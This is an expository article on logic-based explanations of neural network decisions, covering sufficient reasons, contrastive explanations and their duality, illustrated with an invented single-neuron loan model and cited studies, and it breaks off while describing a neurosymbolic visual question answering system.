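# Logic-based explanations of neural network decisions and how far they make learned models auditable

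## Neural networks, logical rules and what an auditor needs

A logic-based explanation of a neural network's decision is a statement in formal logic about which parts of the input guarantee that decision, or which changes to the input would reverse it. The statement is precise enough for a computer program to test it against the network and, if the program finishes, produce a proof or a counterexample. Such explanations belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of learned models understandable to people. Most methods in that field score or highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter, without proving anything about them. That may be enough for a developer looking for bugs, but someone refused a loan by a bank, or a regulator reviewing the refusal, has reason to ask for more than scores and highlights.

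### Classifiers, features and weights

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as "accept" or "refuse". The input consists of features, such as the pixels in an image, the fields on a form or the characters in a string. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a formal definition that most of the field shares. Number the features from 1 to m, and give each feature i a domain Dᵢ, the set of values it can take. The feature space F = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ is the set of all possible combinations of values, and the classifier is a function κ from F to the set of classes K. The only other condition is that κ must not be constant, because there is little to explain about a model that returns the same class for every input.

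This definition does not depend on how a classifier works internally. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, uses the example of a classifier that takes the results of three medical tests, computes the probability that the patient is pregnant, and returns "yes" if that probability is at least 0.90. The classifier computes with probabilities, but its behavior can be written as a table with eight rows, one for each combination of test results, with a yes or no in each. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call this the decision function and point out that it describes the classifier's behavior unambiguously, however the classifier is implemented. Logical explanations are about the decision function, so the same definitions work for decision trees, probabilistic models and neural networks.

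A neural network computes its decision function with neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a simple further step such as comparison with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone who holds the finished network can read every weight in it, so in one sense it hides nothing. The trouble is that the weights do not display the function. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give a case with a single neuron and three inputs A, B and C, each 0 or 1. The neuron outputs 1 exactly when

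1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

Working through the eight possible inputs gives a rule. If C is 0, either A or B is enough; if C is 1, the neuron needs both. A person can use this rule but would be unlikely to guess it from the four numbers. Comparing weights is also a poor way to compare the decisions of two neurons. A neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1 computes exactly the same function as the original. Yet changing only the original's weight on C, from −1.05 to −0.60, changes the rule, because A alone is then enough even when C is 1 (1.15 − 0.60 = 0.55).

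That was one neuron, but in a network with several layers, the outputs of some neurons are the inputs of others, so the effect of any one weight depends on many others. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, already described a trained network as "essentially a 'black box'" and called finding out exactly why it makes a particular decision "a daunting task". Their networks were tiny compared with the largest today, which have trillions of weights.

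An invented lender makes the problem concrete. Its whole model is one neuron with three features, each 0 or 1: *income* is 1 if the applicant earns enough, *no_debt* is 1 if the applicant has no outstanding debts, and *guarantor* is 1 if somebody else has agreed to cover the loan. The neuron accepts an application when

2·income + no_debt + guarantor ≥ 3

and refuses it otherwise. An applicant with all three in their favor, written (1,1,1), scores 4 and gets the loan. The sum shows that the application cleared the threshold. Which of the three facts the decision depended on is a different matter, and the sum alone does not settle it.

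With three yes-or-no features, only eight different applicants are possible, so anyone can check a claim about this lender with pencil and paper. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 features. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have 237 digits. Nobody can list them all, so a claim about all of them needs another kind of check.

### What a solver does

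The check uses implications, written "if P then Q" or P → Q, which are false only when P is true and Q is false. It also uses "for all" (∀), which makes a claim about every member of a set, and "there exists" (∃), which claims that at least one member fits. A "for all" claim is false exactly when a counterexample exists. For example, suppose someone claims that for all inputs, if A is 1, the neuron of Shi and colleagues outputs 1. The input A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1 is a counterexample, because its sum is only 0.10, too low for the neuron to output 1.

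A SAT solver (the name is short for "satisfiability") is a program that takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. The symbols are ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". Given

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b),

the solver can set b to true, which satisfies both parts, and it returns those values. Now add a further condition, ¬b. Since b must be false, the left-hand part needs a to be true and the right-hand part needs a to be false. No values work, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories") do the same job for formulas that also contain statements about numbers, such as inequalities, and this suits neurons well. Solvers for mixed-integer linear programming, a technique from optimization, can play the same part.

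A solver proves a "for all" claim by showing that no counterexample exists. Suppose the claim is that the neuron above outputs 1 whenever A is 1 and C is 0. The solver searches for an input with A = 1, C = 0 and a weighted sum below 0.52. The sum can only be 1.15 or 2.10, depending on B, so these conditions are unsatisfiable and the claim holds for every input.

To explain a whole network's decision this way, each neuron must first be translated into conditions of this sort. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) does this for the rectified linear unit, a very common type of neuron that outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron gets an extra 0-or-1 variable that records which case applies, along with a few linear constraints for each case. Together, these constraints describe the whole network.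 The solver can then search for a way to satisfy them along with the condition that the decision comes out differently.

This search can be very slow. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, which roughly means that a method guaranteed to solve every such formula quickly would also solve a huge family of other hard problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method, but solvers have become good enough for routine use in checking hardware and software. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a history of these programs, describes a race between twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers. The result showed that better algorithms had contributed more to this progress than better hardware.

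The same history describes how solver results became easier to check, which matters a good deal for auditing. When a solver returns values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. When early solvers returned "unsatisfiable", users more or less had to trust the result. Modern solvers can write out a proof that a separate program checks step by step, even when the proof is far too long for a person to read (the proof for one problem about Pythagorean triples can exceed 200 terabytes). An outsider therefore does not have to trust the solver. However, the proof covers only the formula, and somebody still has to make sure that the formula matches the network. This gap is real, since publicly available programs for computing logical explanations have turned out to contain bugs, as Marques-Silva (2026) notes in *Trustable Explainable AI*.

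### Three places where logic can enter

The idea of explaining a machine's decisions with rules is older than modern neural networks. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical program MYCIN, used rules that people had written, and they could display the rules that led to a conclusion. When learned networks began to outperform hand-written rules, researchers tried to extract rules from the networks.

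In the 1990s, researchers mostly explained neural networks by extraction, which means building a readable stand-in for the network, called a surrogate. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program that uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It feeds examples to the network, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the features, that imitates those answers. When it needs more examples to choose a question, TREPAN generates them and runs them through the network too. The tree's fidelity, the share of test examples on which it gives the same class as the network, ranged from 85.7% on a DNA-recognition task to 95.9% on the voting records of members of Congress.

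Those are good numbers for trees with at most 15 questions. But fidelity on heart-disease data was 94.1%, so the tree gives about one patient in seventeen a different class from the network. For those patients, the path through the tree explains a decision the network never made. Even when the tree and the network give the same class, they may depend on different features. Towell and Shavlik wrote of their own extraction method that nothing short of exactly copying the network can limit the kinds of differences between it and the extracted rules.

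Rules can also be built into a network before training. Towell and Shavlik translated an incomplete set of expert rules into the initial wiring of a network, trained the network on examples to correct them, and then extracted the improved rules. Many newer designs keep the rules in logical form throughout. In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network turns raw input into symbols, and logical rules derive the decision from those symbols. DeepProbLog, one of the systems described in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025), uses a network to attach probabilities to facts, runs a logic program on those facts, and sends the error in the final answer back through the program to train the network. A neurosymbolic version of the invented lender might use a network to read scanned payslips and set *income* to 1 or 0, and then apply the loan rule. Everyone could read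 the rule, but how the network read the payslip would be as opaque as before. Rader and Russo also find that most of the test problems in their part of the field have simple inputs that do not reflect real-world conditions, and that the systems rely heavily on hand-written knowledge.

The third approach leaves the network as it is and proves facts about it, either with a solver or by converting its decision function into a logical form that is easy to query. It is the newest of the three as a way of explaining individual decisions. Shih and colleagues introduced prime-implicant explanations for probabilistic classifiers in 2018. Ignatiev and colleagues independently developed abductive explanations, which appeared in early 2019, and computed them for neural networks. The two definitions are equivalent. Both describe a sufficient reason, which is a set of features whose values guarantee the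 decision whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. The networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, and Marques-Silva sees "no observable improvements since then" in computing plain explanations of this kind for neural networks.

Most research has gone into methods other than formal proof. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, sorts 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning into three groups: 79 extract knowledge from a trained network, 71 inject it during training, and 123 are hybrids in which networks and symbols work side by side. The review also covers formal proofs about networks but gives them no category of their own. This distribution is awkward for an auditor, because only a proof about the network is a statement about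 the deployed model from the outset. A surrogate needs separate evidence that it matches the model, and built-in rules are only as good as the symbols they receive.

### What an auditor asks

An auditor here is any outside party, such as a regulator, an expert witness or a consumer organization, who has to judge whether people should rely on the stated reason for a decision. Suppose the invented lender writes to its applicant, "We granted the loan because you have sufficient income and no debts." The auditor can ask three questions about that reason.

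The sentence fits what people expect of lenders, but that is not evidence about the neuron. It must be true of the model that made the decision, not just of a similar one. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks separately on the same congressional voting records and computed an explanation of each network's decision about the same member of Congress. The explanations contained between three and five votes. Some of this variation may arise because a single network can have several valid explanations for one decision, but Ignatiev and colleagues also warn that randomness in training can make the networks compute different functions. A lender that retrains its model therefore cannot assume that an earlier explanation still holds.

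**Do its symbols match their names?** A proof about *no_debt* applies to whatever feature has that name. If the lender's software sets *no_debt* to 1 whenever the credit bureau has no file on someone, the proof is still valid, but the sentence in the letter may be false. Learned symbols are riskier because training can change what they stand for. To label their extracted rules, Towell and Shavlik had to assume that training does not significantly alter the meaning of a network's units. They found that the meanings were usually quite stable in the networks they examined, but cited earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

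The lender may have a valid proof but keep it and the weights private, in which case no one else can check it and the applicant has to take the lender's word. To check a proof about the network, an auditor needs the weights and some assurance that they belong to the model in use. An auditor can partly test a surrogate without the weights, by sending inputs to the model and comparing its answers with the surrogate's. Whether the law obliges the owner to allow either check is a separate question. Researchers have so far given little thought to outside auditors. Stan and colleagues found explicit links to policy or risk controls in only a minority of the studies they reviewed.

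## Sufficient reasons and the inputs that fix a decision

The invented lender's letter gives two facts, sufficient income and no debts, as the reason for the loan. We can test this claim exactly by fixing those two features at the applicant's values, letting *guarantor* take any value, and checking whether the neuron can still output a refusal. If it can't, the two facts were enough for the approval.

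### The definition

Let v = (v₁, …, vₘ) be the input whose decision someone wants explained, and let c be the class that the classifier κ gives it. A set X of features is sufficient for the decision when

∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c.

A set of features X is sufficient if every possible input x that agrees with v on the features in X gets class c, whatever values the other features take in their domains. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set in which every feature is needed. If any one feature is removed, some input that agrees with v on the rest gets a different class. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, call a sufficient set that may still contain superfluous features a weak abductive explanation, or weak AXp. The set of all features is always sufficient, because the only input that agrees with v on every feature is v itself.

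The applicant (1,1,1) has three features, so there are eight sets of features to check. The weights in 2·income + no_debt + guarantor are all positive, so the worst case for a set is when every feature outside it is 0.

| Features held at 1 | Lowest possible score | Guarantees the loan (score ≥ 3)? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no |
| *no_debt* | 1 | no |
| *guarantor* | 1 | no |
| *income* | 2 | no |
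| *no_debt*, *guarantor* | 2 | no |
| *income*, *no_debt* | 3 | yes |
| *income*, *guarantor* | 3 | yes |
| all three | 4 | yes, with one feature to spare |

The decision has two sufficient reasons, {*income*, *no_debt*} and {*income*, *guarantor*}. The letter passes the test, and so would a letter that cited the guarantor and left out the debts.

### The deletion algorithm

Testing every subset of features is infeasible for a large input, since m features have 2ᵐ subsets. The usual method needs only one test per feature. It relies on a verifier, a program that either proves a property of a network for every input in a given set or finds an input that violates the property.

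1. Start with X containing every feature.
2. Take one untested feature out of X, so that it can vary.
3. Ask the verifier whether any input agrees with v on the features still in X and gets a different class.
4. If there is no such input, leave the feature out for good. If there is one, put the feature back.
5. Carry on until every feature has had its turn.

For the loan, suppose we test the features in the order *income*, *no_debt*, *guarantor*. Freeing *income* allows the input (0,1,1), which scores 2 and is refused, so *income* stays in the set. Freeing *no_debt* leaves a score of at least 3, so *no_debt* is removed. Freeing *guarantor* as well allows (1,0,0), which scores 2, so *guarantor* stays in the set. The resulting sufficient reason is {*income*, *guarantor*}.

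With a real network the verifier works on constraints, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example small enough to follow by hand. Their network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and one rectified linear unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. The class is 1 if the unit's output t is above 0. In logical form the unit becomes

x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 = t − s, with t ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0,

plus a 0-or-1 variable that forces either t or s to be 0. The input to explain is (1,0), which has class 1. To test x₁, the solver looks for a solution with x₂ = 0 and t = 0. It finds one (x₁ = 0 and s = 0.5), so x₁ must stay. To test x₂, it looks for a solution with x₁ = 1 and t = 0. The left side is then at least 0.5 while the right side is at most 0, so no solution exists and x₂ can go. The sufficient reason is {x₁}.

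A feature put back early cannot become superfluous later, after other features have been removed. It was put back because the verifier found a counterexample that agreed with v on every other feature then in X. Later steps only remove features from X, so the same counterexample still fits, and one pass is enough. The idea is much older than explainable AI. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace it to 1991 work on systems of constraints that contradict each other, and mention that some authors find it implicit in John Stuart Mill's writing of 1843.

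### Why the order matters

*Income* is kept whatever order the features are tested in. Of the other two features, whichever is tested first is removed, and the other then has to stay. The programmer chooses between them, perhaps without noticing, by listing the features in some order, since nothing about the applicant or the neuron determines which one is removed.

To avoid this, one could test each feature separately against the full set and drop all those that pass, but on the loan that gives a wrong answer. With *income* and *guarantor* fixed, *no_debt* can vary without changing the decision, and with *income* and *no_debt* fixed, so can *guarantor*. If both are dropped, however, the applicant may score only 2, which is below the threshold. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes such features as "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical". Its method drops features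 in groups, but first adds up how far each one could push the output towards another class. The loan applicant clears the threshold by 1, and freeing *no_debt* or *guarantor* can lower the score by 1 each, so the method can drop either feature but not both. In a deep network it has only cautious upper bounds on these effects, so it may keep a feature that it could have dropped, but it never drops one wrongly.

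Order matters far more with images. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3, and ran the deletion algorithm over the 784 pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. The algorithm dropped the top of the image and kept a mass of pixels at the bottom. They concede that this result is logically correct but may not give a user "any reasonable hint" about why the image got its class. Starting with the pixels farthest from the center produced a different set, and starting with the dark pixels produced another, though all of them were valid for the same network and image. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order is also circular, because it requires prior knowledge of which features matter, which is what people want to learn from the explanation.

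### Minimal and minimum

The deletion algorithm returns a minimal set, one from which no feature can be removed. A minimum set is one of the smallest possible size. Both of the loan's sufficient reasons have two features, so both are minimum as well as minimal. If the lender lowers its threshold from 3 to 2, however, *income* alone guarantees the loan, and so do *no_debt* and *guarantor* together. The pair is minimal, because neither feature is enough alone, but it is not minimum. If the algorithm tests *income* first, it drops *income* and returns the pair.

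Ignatiev and colleagues find a minimum set by guessing and correcting. Each counterexample rules out some guesses, because a sufficient set has to fix at least one feature on which the counterexample differs from the original input. Each guess is a smallest set that meets all the requirements found so far. With the relaxed lender, the program starts with the empty set and might get the counterexample (0,0,0), so the set must contain at least one feature. Suppose it then tries {*no_debt*}. The input (0,1,0) scores 1 and is a counterexample, so the set must include *income* or *guarantor*. The program tries {*income*}, and the search ends because the verifier finds no counterexample.

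The deletion algorithm calls the verifier once per feature, whereas the search for a minimum set can need exponentially many calls. Ignatiev and colleagues ran both on networks trained on 12 small datasets, with half an hour for each dataset. The search for minimum sets did not finish on three of them. On the other nine, their averages work out at about 58% of the features for minimal sets and 53% for minimum sets. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, searching for minimum sets reduced the average size from 11.4 features to 9.4 but increased the time per explanation from 0.06 to 2.89 seconds. For the digit images, a minimal set took about 53 seconds to find and contained, on average, about 500 of the 784 pixels. The search found no minimum set within an hour. Ignatiev and colleagues judged the overall advantage of minimum sets "questionable", and that seems right for networks, because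 a reader who cannot take in 11 features will not find 9 much easier.

Minimum sets are easy to compute for models that decide by a single weighted sum, as the loan neuron does. One can rank the features by how far each could lower the score, then free them from smallest to largest as long as their combined effect stays within the margin. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) uses a greedy algorithm for such models, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. When several minimum sets exist, as they do for the original lender, size alone doesn't determine which one to give as the explanation.

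### Counting over all the reasons

Another response is to stop choosing. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, propose giving each feature a number, the share of all sufficient reasons that contain it:

FFA(i) = (number of sufficient reasons containing i) ÷ (number of sufficient reasons).

For the original lender, *income* is in both reasons and each of the other two inputs is in one, so the formal feature attribution is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, recommend this as an "unbiased" measure of influence. It is unbiased in the sense that it doesn't depend on anyone choosing one reason over another.

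The attribution also loses information. For the relaxed lender, whose reasons are {*income*} and {*no_debt*, *guarantor*}, every feature gets 0.5, although only *income* is enough alone. *No_debt* and *guarantor* also get 0.5 from both lenders, even though the original lender treats them as substitutes and the relaxed one needs them together (if *income* is left aside). Yu and colleagues anticipate part of this and offer a weighted version, in which a reason with k features contributes 1/k instead of 1. This puts *income* ahead for the relaxed lender, with (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), but the original lender gets the same numbers, so the weighted scores don't distinguish the two rules. The attribution is a fair summary of the reasons, but it doesn't show which sets of features guarantee the decision.

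It is more convincing as a check on LIME and SHAP, popular scoring programs that estimate each feature's importance from samples of the model's behavior. Yu and colleagues explain a model made of boosted trees (many small decision trees whose outputs are added together) that predicts whether someone earns less than $50,000. One person's prediction has two sufficient reasons: education together with working hours, and education together with marital status. LIME and SHAP both also gave weight to the person's relationship within the household, which is in neither reason. Across 11 datasets, the average correlation between their rankings and the formal one ranged from −0.39 to 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

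Those figures take the formal attribution as the standard, so they cannot show that it is the better measure. An example from Marques-Silva is stronger evidence. In a small tree that predicts a number, fixing feature 1 at its actual value fixes the output, whatever the values of features 2 and 3. Yet the exact SHAP score of feature 1 is 0, while features 2 and 3 score −0.0625 and −0.25. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others, and here the positive and negative effects of feature 1 cancel out. Someone relying on the scores would wrongly conclude that the output depended on features 2 and 3 and not on feature 1.

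Exact attribution requires finding every sufficient reason, and there may be very many. Programs find them using a duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations, and can stop early and return an estimate. After 20 minutes of searching on images shrunk to 100 pixels, Yu and colleagues' rankings had a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.92 with the exact ones.

### Does a guarantee explain?

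The set guarantees the decision. To conclude that it therefore explains the decision, one must also assume that the decision depended on the features in the set, that naming them answers the question "why?", and that the decision consists only of the class.

The guarantee holds if the verifier is correct and the formula matches the network. Explanations without this guarantee can give the same reason for opposite decisions. In an example invented by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, a bank approves Bessie's loan and declines Clive's, but gives both of them the same reason, an age range and an income range. This can't happen with sufficient reasons, because if those two facts guaranteed approval, Clive would have been approved too. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that earlier studies found similar clashes in up to 99.7% of cases for some datasets and models. Sufficient reasons tend to be longer,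 however, because the guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur in practice.

The assumption about dependence is much weaker. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) states that the requirement that no feature be removable identifies "the inputs the model actually relies on". The loan is a counterexample. {*income*, *no_debt*} meets the requirement and omits *guarantor*, but {*income*, *guarantor*} meets it just as well. This applicant would still have received the loan with debts, since (1,0,1) scores 3, so a customer who concluded from the letter that paying off a credit card had made the difference would be wrong. The requirement means only that the decision could change if any feature in the set were allowed to vary along with everything outside it. Marques-Silva's survey uses more careful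 terms, calling a feature necessary if it is in every sufficient reason and relevant if it is in at least one. Here *income* is necessary, and the other two are only relevant. Showing that a feature is necessary requires knowing something about all the reasons, and a single letter gives only one. The lender is also free to cite whichever valid reason looks best.

Naming the features that fix a decision only partly explains why the network made it. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a network that diagnoses flu from four facts about a patient, with sneezing and a headache as a possible explanation. If those symptoms are a sufficient reason, the network would diagnose flu in anyone who had them, whatever their weight and age. But this cannot show whether the network has learned something about flu or a quirk of the clinic's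 records, because sufficient reasons depend only on the decision function. Two networks that compute the same function in entirely different ways have the same sufficient reasons.

Sufficient reasons can look odd. In the digit images, none of the explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues show for a 1 follows the shape of the digit. A 1 often fits inside a 3, so an explanation has to include pixels outside the stroke to rule out a 3. The explanation makes some sense once someone points this out, but the people who did so already knew what the digits look like. A sufficient reason identifies what was enough for the decision. That may be all an applicant needs to hold a lender to its own rule, but it is not enough for a regulator who wants to know whether the rule is sensible.

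### When the class survives and the confidence does not

The remaining assumption, that only the class matters, fails whenever people act on a model's confidence. Many classifiers compute a score s and turn it into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the lender did this with the amount by which an applicant clears the threshold, the applicant (1,1,1) would have s = 1 and a confidence of 0.73. Holding only *income* and *no_debt* fixed guarantees only that s is at least 0, so the loan would still be approved, but the confidence could fall to 0.50, which favors neither outcome.

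In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) quantify this objection with a minimum confidence threshold, the score closest to the decision boundary among all inputs that fit an explanation. They adapt the deletion algorithm so that each time it frees a feature, an optimizer computes this worst-case score, replacing the check on whether the class can change. The algorithm puts the feature back if the score falls short of a level the user has chosen. Setting that level at the decision boundary produces ordinary sufficient reasons. For the loan applicant, any level above the boundary forces all three features into the explanation.

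They tested the method on boosted trees, using 100 randomly chosen inputs from each class of four datasets. The table gives averages for the positive class. The last column shows results when the user requires the worst-case score to be at least 75% of the original input's score.

| Dataset (features) | Model's confidence in the input | Ordinary sufficient reason: guaranteed confidence, size | Confidence-aware version: guaranteed confidence, size |
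|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59, 3.5 features | 0.81, 5.3 features |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58, 4.9 features | 0.84, 6.7 features |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62, 3.3 features | 0.99, 8.0 features |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52, 13.3 features | 0.89, 19.1 features |

The collapse in guaranteed confidence is common. On Spambase, the ordinary explanation of a prediction made with 92% confidence typically guarantees barely more than 50%. The repair works, but it lengthens explanations more than Chagas and colleagues suggest. They measure the growth against the number of features in the dataset and call it modest. Relative to the size of the ordinary explanation, the growth ranges from 38% on Adult to 143% on Mushroom.

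For between 1% and 34% of inputs, depending on the dataset and class, a different explanation of the same size guaranteed higher confidence, which is a further sign that the first explanation found can be arbitrary. In one example from Adult, the ordinary explanation had five features, including age and occupation, and guaranteed a confidence of 0.51. For the same person and model, the confidence-aware explanation had six features and guaranteed 0.89. It left out age and occupation and added capital losses, working hours and marital status.

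Chagas and colleagues expect the method to carry over to neural networks but have not tested it on them. The confidence also comes from the model itself, which can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A lender could instead use a model with a reject option, like the ones Fernandes and Rocha study. These models abstain when the score lies between two thresholds and can pass the case to a person. A sufficient reason for acceptance then guarantees a score above the upper threshold, so it can no longer cover borderline applicants. But abstentions also need explanations, which tend to be longer because they have to guarantee that the score stays between the two thresholds.

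## Contrastive explanations and what would change a decision

People who ask why something happened often mean why it happened instead of something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that to explain "Why P rather than Q?", one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. P is called the fact, and Q, the outcome the person had in mind instead, is called the foil. Tim Miller's 2019 review of social-science research popularized the idea in explainable AI, where researchers now often argue that people want a contrast even when they don't state it.

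*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that hires Alice and turns down Bob, though both are qualified. Alice publishes on machine learning, which makes her an AI expert under the company's rules, while Bob publishes in pure mathematics. A full account of why the company hired Alice would mention that she is qualified, but that doesn't help Bob, who is also qualified and wants to know how he and Alice differ.

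Some philosophers deny that "why P rather than Q?" is a special kind of question and split it into two ordinary ones, why P and why not Q. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the two answers may have nothing in common, so the person who asked has to do the comparison. For example, Bob would count as an AI expert if he published on machine learning or if he merely worked in the field, but only the first condition matches the reason for hiring Alice.

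### The definition

For a classifier, the fact is the class c that the model κ gives to the input v, and the simplest foil is "any other class". A set Y of features can change the decision when

∃x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

In words, at least one possible input matches v on every feature outside Y but gets a different class. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a set of features that can change the decision, but no longer can if any feature is removed from the set.

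The applicant (1,1,1) gets the loan because 2·income + no_debt + guarantor is at least 3. Changing *income* alone gives (0,1,1), which scores 2, so the lender refuses. Changing only *no_debt* or only *guarantor* leaves a score of 3, which is still enough. Changing those two together gives (1,0,0), which scores 2. The decision therefore has two contrastive explanations, {*income*} and {*no_debt*, *guarantor*}.

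The definition treats all other classes alike, as Cuartas Granada and colleagues say of their own version. This loses nothing when there are only two classes. But if someone asks why a network classified a digit as a 3 rather than an 8, an altered image that the network classifies as a 5 doesn't answer the question. To answer it, the last condition must become κ(x) = q, where q is the foil, the class the person expected.

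### Altered inputs, nearest edits and advice

A contrastive explanation names the features to change but not their new values. This hardly matters with yes-or-no features, since each can change in only one way. But if the lender used annual income in dollars, {*income*} would mean only that some other income leads to another decision. A counterfactual supplies the new values by describing one concrete altered input. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who is not eligible for a loan with an income of $20,000 but would have been with $35,000. Amgoud and Cooper call explanations that leave the change unspecified "of no use to a human user". That is fair for Alice but too strong in general, because it helps an auditor to know that one feature can flip a decision by itself.

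Alice might also have qualified with $30,000. A nearest edit is the counterfactual closest to the original input, and what counts as closest depends on how one measures distance. If every changed feature costs 1, the nearest edit that loses (1,1,1) the loan is a change to *income*. If changing *income* costs 5 and changing either of the others costs 1, the nearest edit changes *no_debt* and *guarantor*. Both sets are contrastive explanations whatever the costs, because the definition only requires that nothing in the set be superfluous. (For strings, the nearest edit is related to a well-known problem, computing the minimum edit distance.)

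An applicant who wants advice needs more than a contrastive explanation. The applicant (1,0,0) earns enough but has debts and no guarantor, and the lender refuses them. The contrastive explanations are {*no_debt*} and {*guarantor*}, since either change would raise the score to 3. The classifier cannot be used to determine whether this person can clear the debts or find a guarantor, or whether the lender will still be using the same model by then.

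### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

The approved applicant had two sufficient reasons, {*income*, *no_debt*} and {*income*, *guarantor*}. Each shares a feature with both contrastive explanations, {*income*} and {*no_debt*, *guarantor*}. A set that shares at least one feature with every set in a collection is a hitting set of that collection, and it is minimal if no feature can be dropped. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

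The proof relies on the fact that a set X of features is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside X cannot change the decision. Both conditions mean that no input agreeing with v on X gets a different class.

1. Every sufficient set hits every contrastive explanation. If a sufficient set X missed one, that explanation would lie entirely outside X, and the decision could change while every feature in X kept its value. For the loan, a sufficient set must contain *income*, and it must contain *no_debt* or *guarantor*.
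2. Every set H that hits all the contrastive explanations is sufficient. Suppose it were not. Some input would then agree with v on H and still get another class. The features on which that input differs from v can change the decision, so removing the superfluous ones leaves a contrastive explanation. But all of these features lie outside H, so H would have missed it.
3. The sufficient sets and the hitting sets are therefore the same sets, and so are the minimal ones. For the loan, the minimal hitting sets consist of *income* plus one of the other two features.
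4. For the reverse, the first step also shows that any set that can change the decision hits every sufficient reason. Now suppose that Y hits every sufficient reason but cannot change the decision. The features outside Y would then be sufficient, so they would contain a sufficient reason that Y missed. The smallest ways to hit both {*income*, *no_debt*} and {*income*, *guarantor*} are {*income*} and {*no_debt*, *guarantor*}.

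The search for minimum sufficient sets by Ignatiev and colleagues uses this duality. It makes every new guess include a feature from each counterexample, so each guess is a hitting set. Duality also makes it easy to show that a feature is necessary. Since {*income*} is a contrastive explanation by itself, every sufficient reason must contain *income*. The single input (0,1,1) proves this, so there is no need to list the sufficient reasons.

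### What it takes to check a contrast

The lender can show that {*income*} can change the decision by providing one input, (0,1,1). Anyone who can run the model can confirm that this input leads to a refusal, without a solver or access to the weights. Showing that {*income*, *no_debt*} guarantees the loan requires ruling out a refusal for every input that has the same values for those two features. There are only two such inputs here, but for an image with 784 black-or-white pixels, of which an explanation fixes 500, the number has 86 digits.

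The easy check shows that a change would reverse the decision, but not that the person needed to change so much. Suppose the lender writes to the refused applicant (1,0,0), "You would have got the loan with no debts and a guarantor." The sentence passes the check because the input (1,1,1) does get the loan, but it is misleading because either change alone would have been enough. To establish that a set of features is minimal, one has to show that no smaller part of it can change the decision, which is again a claim about every input in some set.

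### A system that explains its answers about pictures

In 2023, Eiter, Geibinger and colleagues built contrastive explanations into a system that answers questions about pictures (*A Logic-based Approach to Contrastive Explainability for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*). The pictures come from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes containing cubes, spheres and cylinders. An object detector turns each picture into a list of facts about the size, color, material, shape and position of every object, and another neural network translates the question into a series of steps. The answer is then derived using answer-set programming, a kind of logic programming in which rules describe a problem and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them.

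One of their scenes has six objects, and the question is whether the number of rubber objects to the left of the cube equals the number of metal cylinders. The cube is at horizontal position 150. A brown rubber cylinder is just to its left, at 145, and the only other rubber object is a sphere to the right, at 226. There is also one metal cylinder, so the counts match and the answer is "yes".

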